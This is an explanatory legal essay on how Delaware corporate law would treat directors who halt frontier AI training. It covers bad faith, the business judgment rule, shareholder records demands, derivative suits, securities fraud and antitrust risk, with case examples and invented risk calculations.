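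The justices sorted directors' misconduct by state of mind. A director who intends to harm the company acts in bad faith in the classic sense. One who is merely grossly negligent does not act in bad faith, however poor the decision. A director who consciously disregards a known duty falls between the two, and the justices held that this is bad faith too. They approved three examples of bad faith from the trial judge's opinion, without treating them as a complete list. The most important for a halt is intentionally acting for a purpose other than the company's best interests. The others are acting with intent to break the law and deliberately ignoring a known duty to act.

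Delaware law firmly separates carelessness from bad faith, partly to preserve directors' financial protections. If gross negligence automatically counted as bad faith, the charter clause on damages would be nearly useless, and so would the Delaware rule that lets a company cover the legal costs and liabilities of a director who acted in good faith.

A board that stopped its AI program on a hunch, after a twenty-minute discussion, might well breach the duty of care, but its members would pay no damages if the charter had the usual clause. Yet directors who studied the evidence for six months could be personally liable, despite their care, if they then wrote that they were acting against the shareholders' interests. Laster made a similar point about Meta, whose charter has such a clause. If McRitchie had been right about whom the directors served, the clause would not have protected them, because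 directors who deliberately pursue the wrong objective "conceivably acted in bad faith". The same logic would apply to directors who pursued humanity's interests when the law required them to pursue Meta's.

### A gift to charity and a stand in politics

Courts have long let companies spend money on outsiders through charitable gifts. In *Theodora v. Henderson* (1969), a minority shareholder of Alexander Dawson, Inc., a Delaware company majority-owned by its president, objected to its gift of stock worth about $528,000 to a charitable trust. Pearce (2015) recounts in *The Rights of Shareholders in Authorizing Corporate Philanthropy* that the Delaware court upheld the gift because it was reasonable. The court judged reasonableness using the federal limit on tax-deductible gifts as a guide, then 5% of a company's income. The gift was about 2.8% of Alexander Dawson's $19.1 million income. After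 tax savings, each dollar given cost the shareholders only about fifteen cents.

That yardstick would be of little use to directors defending a halt. A company with an income of $100 billion could give away $5 billion a year, and stopping frontier AI work might cost many times as much. But on Laster's account of *Theodora*, the court allowed the gift because the directors rationally believed that it would promote the company's value. A halting board would do better under that reading, because it would have to show that it rationally believed the halt served the company's interests but would not face a cap on the amount.

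Occidental Petroleum, an oil company, later made a much larger gift. It agreed to build a museum for the art collection of its chairman, Armand Hammer, at a cost of about $50 million, and to spend another $35.6 million on an annuity to help run it. Eight independent directors reviewed the plan with help from outside lawyers, who had given each board member a 96-page memorandum. The directors expected the museum to bring the company goodwill. Occidental had already sponsored tours of the collection, mostly to countries where it did business or hoped to.

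Shareholders sued over the gift, and some objected when others agreed to settle. In *Kahn v. Sullivan* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the settlement, including the lower court's view that the business judgment rule would very probably have protected the directors. Because the justices were reviewing a settlement, they did not finally decide whether the gift was lawful. Pearce notes that the lower court had called the settlement's benefit "meager". Still, if Delaware judges were that lenient about a museum named after the chairman, they would presumably tolerate a safety decision from which no director gained anything.

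Disney's political dispute with Florida is a closer comparison, because the board risked a real loss to the company's business. In early 2022 Florida's legislature was passing a bill to restrict teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity in schools. Disney at first took no public position, and many employees and creative partners protested. The board held a special meeting on March 8, and the next day the chief executive, Robert Chapek, told shareholders that Disney opposed the bill. After the governor signed it, the company called for its repeal. Florida then took away Disney's control of the special district that governed the land around its Orlando resort.

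Kenneth Simeone, a Disney shareholder, demanded internal records because he suspected that the directors had put their own politics ahead of the company or ignored the danger to the district. Will (2023), in *Kenneth T. Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company*, rejected his request. To inspect records, a shareholder needs only some evidence that gives a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. This is the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law, but Simeone did not meet it. Vice Chancellor Will treated the decision to speak out as an ordinary business decision. Citing *Revlon* and *eBay*, she reasoned that the board could rationally connect its employees' concerns to the company's long-term value. Some directors were involved with a group that opposed the bill, but this did not change the result because nothing suggested that their beliefs had led them to act against Disney's interests.

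The ruling helps a halting board, but less than if Simeone had sued for damages and lost, because Will was deciding only whether he could see documents. She also refused because the purposes he stated were really his lawyers' and Disney had already given him the records he needed. She found no evidence that anyone had warned Disney about the district before Chapek's announcement. A board that stopped its AI program would know from the start that it was giving up revenue, and a plaintiff would emphasize that difference.

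Her reasoning about employees would apply well to an AI company, which depends heavily on a small number of researchers. Some of them have publicly asked for tools to slow the technology down. If the board has good evidence that important staff will leave unless the company suspends training, it has a business reason to do so. It would also have to consider the researchers who would leave because of the suspension.

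### Three ways to record the same halt

Three hypothetical boards receive the same test results, each spend two weeks reviewing them and vote to suspend training. They differ only in the reasons they record in their minutes.

- The directors of the first company write that a serious accident would bring lawsuits, emergency regulation and lasting damage to its reputation, and that suspension better protects its long-term value.
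- At the second company, the directors give the same reasons and add that they do not want to endanger the public, whose trust the business needs.
- The directors of the third company write that continuing would be better for shareholders, but that they have set those interests aside for humanity.

The most conventional choice is to cite only liability, regulation and reputation. A judge is unlikely to call it irrational for a company to avoid being sued or shut down, and the directors need not show that their forecast is correct. This choice is risky if those are not the directors' real reasons. If their emails discuss only saving lives, a plaintiff will call the reasons in the minutes a pretext, and a judge may then doubt the rest of the minutes.

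Citing public safety alongside the business case is probably as safe as citing the business case alone, and it is more believable. *Revlon* expressly allows directors to consider people other than shareholders. In the 1989 litigation over Time Inc.'s takeover defense, the Delaware Court of Chancery recognized that the directors might have cared about "the larger role of the enterprise in society". But as Will notes, it found too little reason to think this concern had led them to sacrifice shareholders' long-run returns. Directors can therefore have a second motive if they also believe in the business case.

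A literal reading of the *Disney* example about acting for "a purpose other than" the company's interests could put a director in the wrong for wanting to help both the company and the public. That reading would be hard to reconcile with *Revlon* and the Time case. A careful board would still explain how the two concerns connect, because a bare list of "liability, reputation, public safety" would let a plaintiff argue that the board had halted the program for safety alone.

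The directors who set shareholders' interests aside have come very close to proving the plaintiff's case. A shareholder normally has to prove bad faith, which is difficult because it requires evidence of what directors were thinking, but these directors have supplied that evidence in writing. The conduct they describe is very like the first *Disney* example, and a charter clause on damages would not cover it. The judges in *Shlensky* suggested business reasons that Wrigley had never given, but Wrigley's board had not recorded a finding that lights would be better for the Cubs' shareholders.

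The directors' lawyers could still argue that a catastrophe would have ruined the company along with everyone else, so the halt served shareholders whatever reasons the directors recorded in the minutes. The argument has some force because it may well be true, and a judge might be reluctant to punish people for trying to prevent a disaster. But the directors would be asking the court to disbelieve the reasons they themselves recorded.

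### When the numbers favor continuing

The three sets of minutes leave out the hardest case, in which an honest board calculates that the company should continue its AI program. Suppose, using invented figures, that continuing will gain shareholders $200 billion if nothing goes wrong. If there is a catastrophic accident, they will instead lose all of their $3 trillion of equity, and the public will lose another $50 trillion. Suppose also that if the company halts, the shareholders keep their equity but give up the whole $200 billion.

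Let p be the probability of the accident. In billions of dollars, the shareholders' expected gain from continuing is

(1 − p) × 200 − p × 3,000 = 200 − 3,200p

This is zero when p is 200 ÷ 3,200, or 6.25%. On average, halting leaves shareholders better off financially only if the accident is more likely than that.

| Probability of accident | Shareholders' expected result from continuing | Public's expected loss |
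|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | gain of $192 billion | $125 billion |
| 2% | gain of $136 billion | $1 trillion |
| 6.25% | zero | $3.125 trillion |
| 10% | loss of $120 billion | $5 trillion |

At a 2% probability, the public's expected loss is more than seven times the shareholders' expected gain. If directors could count everyone's losses equally, and the public gained nothing from the program, they would stop at any probability above about 0.38%. Between 0.38% and 6.25%, a halt is better for shareholders and the public together but worse for the shareholders alone. McRitchie's theory might have required directors to stop somewhere in that range, because a diversified investor would bear part of the public's loss. Under firm-specific duties, directors can count the public's loss only to the extent that it affects the company.

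Making the company liable for all the damage would not increase its shareholders' losses, even if a court awarded $50 trillion. The accident has already wiped out their equity, and they do not have to pay the company's remaining debts themselves. Fear of liability is a better reason for avoiding smaller accidents, which the company would survive and have to pay for.

Even so, the business judgment rule may well protect a halt at 2%. A judge would not normally redo the calculation, and nobody can measure the probability of an accident that has never happened. If the company's safety staff estimate 2% and a respected outside expert estimates 10%, directors may rationally believe the expert. The Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Disney* that the law also protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they chose with reasonable care.

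The calculation also omits other factors that directors could properly consider, such as lesser accidents, the chance that a frightened government will ban the product, and the effect on recruitment. More importantly, it assumes that the company must either continue at full speed or give up the entire gain. Suppose that suspending training for a year would reduce the eventual gain from $200 billion to $160 billion, but would let engineers cut the probability of an accident from 2% to 0.5%. The expected gain would then be 99.5% of $160 billion minus 0.5% of $3 trillion, or about $144 billion, which is $8 billion more than shareholders can expect from continuing at once. A suspension can therefore be more profitable than continuing, even when closing the program would cost shareholders a great deal.

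Directors may also give more weight to risk than a simple average of outcomes would. A diversified investor can absorb the loss of one company, and in 1982 federal appeals judge Ralph Winter gave that as a reason not to penalize directors for risky choices. The firm-specific duty, however, supports more caution. Laster describes shareholders as making a presumptively permanent investment in a presumptively perpetual firm, and someone whose interest is in that firm alone loses everything if it fails. A board could rationally refuse a 2% chance of destroying the firm, especially if each new model carries the same risk. Over ten models, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 18%.

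The legal risk becomes serious when directors have considered all this, still think the company should continue, and halt anyway. Suppose they write that 2% is their own best estimate, that a shorter pause would not help, and that continuing is clearly better for the company even after allowing for regulation and staff. They then halt because the expected loss to the public is $1 trillion. Although many people would admire that reasoning, it is hard to distinguish from the *Disney* example of acting for a purpose other than the company's best interests.

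Recording the $136 billion figure does no harm in itself. Directors who recorded it and explained why they distrusted it would be in a strong position, because they would have shown both care and a business reason. They would be in trouble if they accepted that a halt was worse for the company and chose it anyway. Lawyers could not fix that problem by editing the minutes. If the directors believed 2% but recorded 7%, the record would be false, and a single email could expose it.

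Such a board can still act honestly by looking for a delay or suspension that it believes is good for the company, asking lawmakers to restrict the work, or proposing a charter amendment that narrows the company's purpose.

A board inclined to halt therefore has a reason not to ask for a precise estimate, since a low one could be used against it. But not asking could breach the duty of care.

### Is there a real freedom to give up profit?

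Scholars disagree about whether the board that halted at an admitted 2% would have broken the law or just been open about a lawful choice. Einer Elhauge's *Sacrificing Corporate Profits in the Public Interest* (2005) takes the more permissive view, that directors have discretion to give up some profit for the public's benefit. Pearce relies on it to argue that corporate statutes do not give directors a single duty to maximize profit. Elhauge notes that every state expressly authorizes companies to give money to charity.

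The charity statutes are reasonable evidence that directors need not spend every dollar for the shareholders, since a legislature that wanted them to would have had little reason to mention gifts for the public welfare. But a corporation's power to do something does not settle whether its directors may do it for any reason. A corporation also has the power to buy an airplane, yet its directors would breach their duties if they bought one for their own vacations. The statutes show that a halt for the public's sake can be within the company's powers, which nobody would seriously dispute, but not that directors may knowingly choose one at the shareholders' expense.

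In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, accused some advocates of corporate social responsibility of pretending that the law was more favorable to their aims than it is. Laster quotes him as saying that directors must "make stockholder welfare their sole end" and may consider other interests only as a means to it. Strine thought that people who wanted more protection for workers, consumers or the environment should ask for laws that provide it.

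He has since become more sympathetic to reformers, partly because he thinks corporate money has weakened the political process that was supposed to produce those laws. In a 2021 article he urged directors to use their wide discretion to respect everyone the company affects, so long as they also seek to advance the shareholders' interests. That condition is much the same as the one in *Revlon*, so his later view would support the board that cited business reasons and public safety, but not the one that disregarded shareholders' interests.

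Elhauge and Strine would both protect a board that has a believable business reason, which covers most halts. They disagree about directors who admit to sacrificing profit, and there Strine's view better predicts what a Delaware judge would do. A 2005 Delaware ruling, quoted in Lipton's *The Legitimation of Shareholder Primacy* (2025), described shareholders as the only group whose interests are "an end, rather than an instrument". Laster's opinion in *McRitchie* takes the same approach. Elhauge's view might persuade a sympathetic judge in a close case, but directors would be unwise to risk personal liability by relying on it.

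Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, explains why judges hold to shareholder primacy even though it can seem callous. After the Second World War, people expected business leaders to run companies for the good of the whole community, but that faith faded with the corporate scandals of the 1960s and 1970s. Shareholder primacy replaced it, partly as a compromise to keep politics out of business. Its defenders argue that chief executives have neither the expertise nor the democratic authority to decide what is good for society, while shareholder returns at least give everyone a clear measure of their work. This is a fair objection to a board that halts its AI program for humanity's sake, since nobody elected the directors of Alphabet or Meta to settle questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as how dangerous AI is and what benefits a halt would delay.

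Lipton thinks the compromise is failing, because any system for directing so much capital is bound to be political. The theory also depends on markets and regulators making it expensive for companies to hurt outsiders, so that pursuing profit leads to decent behavior. In the invented example, the $50 trillion loss falls on people the company will never have to repay, and at 2% pursuing profit leads the board to continue. Lipton reads the Delaware judges' insistence on shareholder wealth as "something like a cry for help", an acknowledgment that corporate law cannot control companies and that other regulation must. Such regulation would also help the directors, since a board that stopped because the law required it would not have to show that stopping was profitable.

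## How would a shareholder sue over a halt, and where would the suit fail?

A suit over a halt would probably fail at the motion to dismiss, before discovery. The claim would belong to the company, and a shareholder could pursue it on the company's behalf only by alleging specific facts showing that at least half the board is unfit to decide whether to sue.

Suppose Alphabet's ten directors study test results for two weeks, then vote to suspend the training of stronger models. They record in the minutes that a serious accident would badly hurt the company and endanger the public, whose trust it needs. The share price falls by a fifth. A pension fund that has owned Alphabet stock for years hires lawyers, who need to find something wrong with the vote other than the loss to shareholders.

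### Getting the minutes

The fund would probably start by asking for documents. Section 220 of Delaware's corporate statute lets a shareholder inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The fund would send Alphabet a written demand under oath that states its purpose and the records it wants. If Alphabet refused, or did not reply within five business days, the fund could ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

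Delaware's legislature narrowed this right in March 2025. The Delaware Code now defines "books and records" as nine kinds of document, which do not include emails. The fund would benefit most from board minutes, the materials directors received in connection with the vote, and directors' independence questionnaires.

In *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, Wright (2025) explained that a shareholder who wants more must meet a heavier burden, showing a compelling need for the extra records and proving by clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary. Wright, a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, gave Robert Moran nearly everything he requested, but only because Unation, an events company, never properly defended the case, whereas Alphabet certainly would. Under an exception in the statute, the court may order a company that has no minutes to produce their functional equivalent. A board that kept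 no record of its vote to halt could therefore have to hand over its emails.

The fund would also need a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing, and the fall in the share price would not be enough. Will refused Simeone's request even though Disney's stock had fallen from $145.70 to $91.84 during its dispute with Florida.

A leak to a newspaper would help the fund more. *The Delaware Supreme Court Issues a 3-2 Split Decision Allowing Post-Demand Evidence* (Rosenello and Brown, 2026) describes a dispute over the sale of the media company Paramount. The justices all agreed that a shareholder may rely on articles from a reputable news outlet. By three votes to two, they also allowed evidence that emerged after the shareholder's demand, though only in exceptional circumstances. In June 2026 a magistrate went further and gave other Paramount shareholders informal board materials, because a *New York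 Times* article contradicted the formal minutes.

Both rulings applied section 220 as it stood before the 2025 changes. Rosenello and Brown think that the credible-basis test largely survived those changes, but that the magistrate's order might come out differently today. If a newspaper reported that Alphabet's directors had privately agreed to sacrifice the shareholders, the fund would probably get the minutes but would have to argue much harder for the emails.

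Alphabet might hand over the minutes. Disney gave Simeone 73 pages while disputing his right to any of them, and withheld its directors' emails. A company can also require the shareholder to agree that the records will count as part of any later complaint. Delaware judges had accepted this condition before the legislature wrote it into the statute, according to Goodwin's *What Are Books and Records* (2025). If the fund then quoted one alarming sentence from the minutes, the judge could also read the rest, including the part about the two weeks of study.

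### Whose claim it is

Delaware judges decide whether a claim is derivative by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive any recovery. If the halt was wrongful, Alphabet lost the profits, and every share lost value in the same proportion as a result. The fund's claim is therefore derivative, and any damages would go to Alphabet.

The fund must have owned its shares when the board voted and must keep them while the case continues. An investor who bought after the price fell could not sue over the halt, and the fund would lose its claim if it sold its stock in protest.

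### Accusing the directors of carelessness

The fund could accuse the directors of carelessness, bad faith or both. Carelessness is easier to allege, because it need not say anything about the directors' motives. The best-known case in which directors lost on this ground is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1985.

Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, arranged to sell it to the financier Jay Pritzker for $55 a share when the stock was trading at about $37. He called a board meeting on a day's notice and described the deal in a twenty-minute talk. The directors approved it after about two hours. They had not read the merger agreement or seen a valuation of the company, and they did not find out that Van Gorkom had suggested the price himself. The Delaware Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the directors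 had been grossly negligent, even though the price was far above the market price. The defendants later settled for $23.5 million.

A board considering a halt should therefore get the test results in writing, time to question the people who ran the tests, and an estimate of what each degree of halt would cost. It should also ask whether better safeguards or a shorter delay would be enough, and what would have to change before training resumed. If the safety staff disagree, the directors would be wise to hear both sides. If an alarming result arrives suddenly, they can delay a release for two weeks and use that time to consider a longer suspension.

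The directors do not have to wait for certainty. In *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), the directors of a grocery company suspended its chief executive partly because of rumors that his allies were planning a walkout. He complained that they had relied on hearsay and should have investigated first. Vice Chancellor Laster replied that the rules of evidence do not apply in a boardroom, and that because gathering information takes time and money, deciding how much to gather is itself a business judgment.

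The two cases are compatible. Trans Union's directors did not ask obvious questions about a sale that they had no urgent need to approve that day. The grocery directors had watched a problem build for months and chose to act before they could prove their fears. A halt based on two weeks of study is much closer to the grocery case, though a plaintiff would point out that the grocery company had already suffered one such walkout, while the catastrophe that Alphabet's directors fear has not yet happened anywhere.

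Even if the fund proved gross negligence, it would probably recover nothing from the directors. *Van Gorkom* alarmed boards and their insurers, and Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 with section 102(b)(7), which lets companies adopt a charter clause that frees directors from damages for carelessness. Nearly every large Delaware company has one. Since 2022, companies have also been able to protect certain senior officers, but less fully.

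| Claim | Can a charter clause bar damages from directors? | From senior officers? |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness, in a derivative suit | Yes | No |
| Carelessness, in a shareholder's own direct suit | Yes | Yes |
| Disloyalty or bad faith | No | No |

Sundar Pichai is both a director and the chief executive of Alphabet. If he carelessly gave the board a wrong summary of the safety tests, the clause would not protect him as an officer in a derivative suit, but the fund would still have to win control of Alphabet's claim against him.

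### Asking the board to sue itself

Because the claim belongs to Alphabet, the board normally decides whether to bring it. The fund could demand that the directors sue themselves, but they would refuse, and a judge would review the refusal under the business judgment rule. By making the demand, the fund would also concede that the board was fit to decide. Plaintiffs therefore usually make no demand and argue that one would have been futile.

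The test for futility comes from the Delaware Supreme Court's *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). In 2016 Facebook's board approved a plan that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep voting control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial. A union pension fund then brought a derivative suit to recover what the first lawsuit had cost the company. It lost because it had not made a demand on the board.

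The judges ask three questions about each director on the board when the suit is filed:

1. Did the director receive a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct?
2. Does the director face a substantial likelihood of liability on any of the claims?
3. Does the director lack independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such liability?

If the answer to any of these is yes for at least half the directors, the shareholder may go ahead without a demand. At Alphabet that means five of the ten. Even if the answer were yes for Page, Brin and Pichai, the fund would still need two of the seven directors whom Alphabet classes as independent. It must also plead particular facts about each of them, not just a general statement that directors protect one another.

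The first question helps the fund only if some director profited from the halt. Alphabet's outside directors own company stock and have just lost money on it.

The second defeats the claim of carelessness. Facebook's charter had the usual clause, and the justices held that a claim covered by the clause does not create a substantial likelihood of liability. The fund therefore needs facts suggesting bad faith. In this example, the board stated in its minutes that the halt serves Alphabet's long-term value, which would hurt the fund's case. If the board had openly set the shareholders' interests aside in the minutes, that would help the fund, and a judge might well excuse the demand.

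On the third question, the shareholder must point to a relationship strong enough to bias a director's judgment. In the Facebook case, the pension fund argued that Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, was beholden to Zuckerberg. It alleged that Netflix bought advertisements from Facebook, that Hastings favored founders' control of their companies, and that both men gave to similar causes. The justices rejected the argument because Hastings might sincerely believe that founders' control makes companies more valuable, and they saw no reason why a shared interest in philanthropy would make him serve Zuckerberg. By the same reasoning, a long-held worry about AI or a donation to AI safety research would not by itself disqualify an Alphabet director.

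This leaves the directors in charge of a claim against themselves, which can seem unfair to the fund. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted that an independent board might decline to pursue even a claim that was likely to succeed, because the lawsuit would cost more than it was worth. It reasoned that a company's lawsuits are assets like any others, and shareholders have no general right to manage them. The judge could therefore dismiss a suit over a halt without deciding whether the halt was sensible.

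### If the case reached trial

If the fund got past the motion to dismiss, it could demand emails and question the directors under oath. Alphabet could respond by appointing a committee of untainted directors to investigate the claim and ask the judge to end it. The judge would check that the committee was independent and had investigated properly. Otherwise the case would go to trial, and *DSM HoldCo* gives some idea of what to expect.

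The company in that case owns Market Basket, a New England chain with ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue. Arthur T. Demoulas ran it very profitably but resisted board supervision. When an earlier board fired him in 2014, employees walked out, customers stayed away and the company nearly went bankrupt. By 2025 his three sisters, who together held most of the votes, had installed three outside directors. Those directors feared another walkout, so they suspended Demoulas and later fired him.

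The three directors and the company asked the Court of Chancery to confirm that their actions were valid. Demoulas argued that they had acted in bad faith to help his sisters win a family feud, and that the company's best interests were obvious because it had done extremely well under his leadership for sixteen years. After a three-day trial with nearly 500 exhibits, Laster ruled for the directors. He found that they could rationally believe that someone else could run the stores and that open conflict with the shareholders was the greater danger. He added that it was too early to know whether they had chosen well.

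Alphabet's directors would make a similar argument. They would concede the AI program had been growing fast but say they feared something worse than slower growth. The fund would have to prove that they did not honestly believe this. Laster noted that a judge cannot read minds and has to infer intent from people's actions and the circumstances, so six months of emails might matter more than a page of minutes.

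If the fund failed to prove bad faith or gross negligence, the judge would look only for a rational purpose. Laster, quoting an earlier case, calls this test "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates". The business reasons in the minutes would presumably satisfy it.

*DSM HoldCo* is an imperfect guide, because Demoulas was fighting for his job and did not have to satisfy the demand requirement. The directors in that case also replaced only one manager and kept the stores open. Halting the company's most promising business is a far larger step, so a judge would probably read the evidence more carefully, even though the test is the same.

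### Calling it waste

A plaintiff with no evidence of bad motives can still allege waste, which means that the company gave something away for no corporate purpose or made an exchange so one-sided that no sensible businessperson could think it had received fair value. Judges treat waste as a form of bad faith, so the charter clause does not cover it, but plaintiffs rarely succeed. Disney's shareholders alleged waste over Michael Ovitz's severance, worth about $130 million after fourteen months' work. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim, partly because Disney's contract with Ovitz required the payment.

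The fund's best example would be the data centers. Suppose, using invented figures, that Alphabet has spent $40 billion on new ones and would have to spend another $10 billion to finish them. Without frontier training, the finished buildings would earn only $6 billion from other work. The $40 billion is spent whatever the board does, so if the unfinished buildings would be worth nothing, stopping construction saves $4 billion. Even if Alphabet pays a large fee to cancel the building contracts, it gets something in return, because it no longer has to pay for the rest of the work.

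Much of the equipment would keep its value, because Alphabet could use the chips for Search, YouTube and its cloud customers, or sell them. If the board left billions of dollars' worth of working chips unused despite having a buyer, a shareholder could bring a claim of waste. If the board destroyed the chips so that nobody could train a dangerous model, it would at least have a purpose, but the directors would need to explain how that purpose served Alphabet. They could perhaps argue that the public would blame Alphabet for an accident on hardware it had sold, but that argument is much weaker than the one for halting its own training.

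### What a court could order

Damages would be hard to calculate even if the fund won. Trans Union's shareholders could compare the price they received with a valuation of the company, but Alphabet's loss would be the profit from models that nobody had trained. The fall in the share price would not establish the amount, because it reflects investors' guesses about those profits. If a judge set damages at $100 billion, ten directors and their insurers could pay only a tiny part of it.

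A shareholder who proves a breach may still not get a useful remedy. A Delaware trial judge canceled Elon Musk's Tesla pay plan, potentially worth $55.8 billion, after finding that the process and the price were unfair. In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored the plan and awarded only nominal damages. According to Kennedys' *Reinforcing the shield* (2026), the justices held that the plaintiff always has the burden of showing that the requirements for relief are met. The fund would have to meet that burden for whatever order it requested.

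The fund could also seek an injunction, which the charter clause would not prevent because it covers only damages. To get one before trial, the fund would have to show that it would probably win, that waiting would cause harm money could not repair, and that this harm outweighed the harm an injunction would do. It could plausibly argue that a company that misses a year of AI progress may never catch up. The directors would reply that the fund was asking the judge to order the activity they considered dangerous.

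Courts are more reluctant to order a party to act than to forbid it from acting. An order to resume training would require a judge to decide how large the next model should be, how many chips to use and which failed safety tests should not stop the work. Someone would also have to supervise engineers who might not want to do it. If the board had been grossly negligent, a more realistic remedy would be to set aside its vote and make it decide again with better information, though the directors could still vote for the same halt.

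Legal fees could put more pressure on Alphabet than the likely judgment. When Facebook abandoned its stock plan, it paid the plaintiffs' lawyers more than $68 million and had spent over $20 million on its own defense, although no judge had ruled against the plan. If Alphabet's board resumed training while the suit was pending, the fund's lawyers might claim credit for the change and ask for a fee.

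### Misleading investors

The business judgment rule does not protect a company that deceives investors. Under section 10(b) of the federal Securities Exchange Act, someone who bought stock at an inflated price can sue over a materially false or misleading statement. The plaintiff must show that the defendants made the statement knowingly or recklessly, and that the truth caused the loss when it came out. Such a suit would challenge what Alphabet told investors before the halt, even if the halt itself was lawful.

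Shareholders used this route in suits against the retailer Target over a socially controversial decision. Target displayed Pride Month merchandise prominently in its stores in 2023, and some customers boycotted the company. Shareholders alleged that Target had hidden the risk of a backlash that cost them billions. They sought damages and a declaration that the 2023 election of Target's directors was void, according to The D&O Diary's *ESG Backlash Securities Suit Against Target Survives Dismissal Motion* (2024).

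In December 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2024) refused to dismiss the case. Other shareholders filed a class action in January 2025, which the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing at its last review that June. Fortune (2025) reported that Florida's attorney general had also sued Target. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the December ruling was not a finding that Target had misled anyone. But it let shareholders pursue a claim they could hardly have brought as a challenge to Target's choice of merchandise.

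Recent investor suits over AI and automation have had mixed results. Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* reports that a New York judge let investors proceed against the healthcare company CVS over alleged half-truths about the effects of its AI use. Another New York judge dismissed a suit against the automation firm UiPath because the investors had not shown that the defendants intentionally inflated the share price, according to Law360's *Software Co. UiPath Beats Investor Suit Over Sales For Good*.

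For Alphabet, the main danger would be what it told investors in the two weeks between the alarming test results and the vote. Its earlier optimism about AI was presumably sincere, and an honest statement does not become fraud because the company later changes its mind. A company also generally does not have to announce every problem immediately. The US Supreme Court held in 2024 that pure silence does not violate the main antifraud rule, although a half-truth can. Investors would have a much better case than the halt itself would give them if an executive told them during those two weeks that the next model was on schedule, knowing that the board might stop it. The same would be true if the company warned that an unsafe model "could" delay a release when one already had.

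The company would normally pay any damages to people who bought shares while the price was too high. Long-term holders like the pension fund would get nothing for shares they bought before then, and as owners they would bear part of the cost. If the share price of a company of Alphabet's size fell by a fifth, the claims could be enormous.

### Stopping together

Directors who fear losing ground to competitors might want them to halt at the same time. Alphabet can halt on its own without breaking antitrust law, and Meta can then independently decide to do the same. But if the companies agree to halt together, customers or the government could sue them under section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Customers who proved an injury could recover three times their losses.

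A sincere concern for safety might not be a defense. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding among its members because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was bad for safety. An agreement to stop training dangerous models differs from one about prices, and a court might accept a narrow safety standard that left the companies free to compete in other ways. A general agreement to stop developing better products would be much harder to defend.

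The business judgment rule would not protect the companies in such a case, and directors who knowingly broke antitrust law would also lose its protection in a later shareholder suit. The companies could more safely ask the government to restrict all of them, because antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even lobbying to reduce competition.

### Voting for other directors

The fund could campaign for a new board without proving that anyone did anything wrong. It could nominate candidates who promised to restart training and ask other shareholders to support them. Section 220 makes this easier than investigating the directors, because when a shareholder makes a proper demand for the list of shareholders, the company has the burden of proving that the purpose is improper.

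At most listed companies, shareholders could use this method to reverse a halt that no judge would overturn. At Alphabet, however, Page and Brin together hold over half the votes. If both supported the halt, the fund would lose the election even with every other shareholder's support.

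## When would a founder's control, an outside interest or a takeover bid remove the protection?

At Alphabet or Meta, a plaintiff would probably argue that the founders wanted the halt and the other directors went along. That alone would not remove the business judgment rule's protection. A court reviews a controlling shareholder's involvement for entire fairness only if he also gets a benefit from the decision that shareholders do not share in proportion to their stock. Laster (2024) calls this a "nonratable benefit" in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*.

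A halt would hurt Zuckerberg financially in the same proportion as Meta's other shareholders, so it would be hard to call it self-dealing. In the *McRitchie* opinion, Laster valued Zuckerberg's Meta stock at about $67.6 billion. At that value, a one-fifth fall in the share price would cost him about $13.5 billion.

Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of Meta's votes but less than 14% of its shares, so he bears less than fourteen cents of every dollar that a halt costs the company's owners. He might gain a clear conscience or public admiration while other shareholders bear most of the loss.

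### Conscience and reputation

The Delaware Code defines a controlling shareholder's transaction to include any act that gives him "a financial or other benefit" that shareholders generally do not receive. The benefit need not be money. If prosecutors agreed to drop an investigation of the founder personally on condition that his company stop training, or a president offered him a government post on that condition, the benefit would probably count because he alone would receive it.

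A founder's moral satisfaction from the halt probably would not remove the protection. If it did, a controlling shareholder with strong views could hardly take part in any decision he cared about without proving its fairness. The fairness test would also fit badly, since it covers fair dealing and fair price, and a company that simply stops work has no counterparty and no price. Whether a better reputation would remove the protection is a closer question. General praise seems too vague to count, but a founder about to run for office on the strength of the halt would be getting a more definite benefit.

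A founder's convictions can still matter as evidence of bad faith. In 1989 litigation over the sale of RJR Nabisco, a food and tobacco company, Chancellor William Allen wrote that hatred, envy, revenge, shame and pride, among other emotions, can lead a director astray just as greed can. He doubted that the business judgment rule could protect a director who put any such emotion ahead of the company's welfare, but he was not persuaded that RJR Nabisco's directors had done so.

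On Allen's reasoning, a plaintiff would have to show that the founder put his conscience ahead of the company. A founder who thinks an accident would be unforgivable and would also ruin Meta has not done that. If he wrote in an email that he refused to be remembered as the man who built this, whatever halting it did to the stock, that would be much stronger evidence against him. The plaintiff would then have to connect that motive to the directors who voted with him.

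### Persuading the board or replacing it

Zuckerberg may argue for a halt in the boardroom like any other director. If the outside directors study the evidence and agree with him, the decision is theirs. If they just obey his instructions, he gains no legal advantage by leaving the formal decision to them, because a controlling shareholder who directs the company through its board takes on a director's duties.

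If the directors refused, the founder could use his votes to remove them. In the closest precedent, Edward Lampert controlled Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, a chain of appliance stores, through his investment funds. One of its two businesses lost more money every year, while the other had just returned to profit. In 2019 a committee of independent directors planned to liquidate the losing business in about eight weeks. The committee valued the company under this plan at up to $9.58 a share, although the stock had spent long periods below $2.

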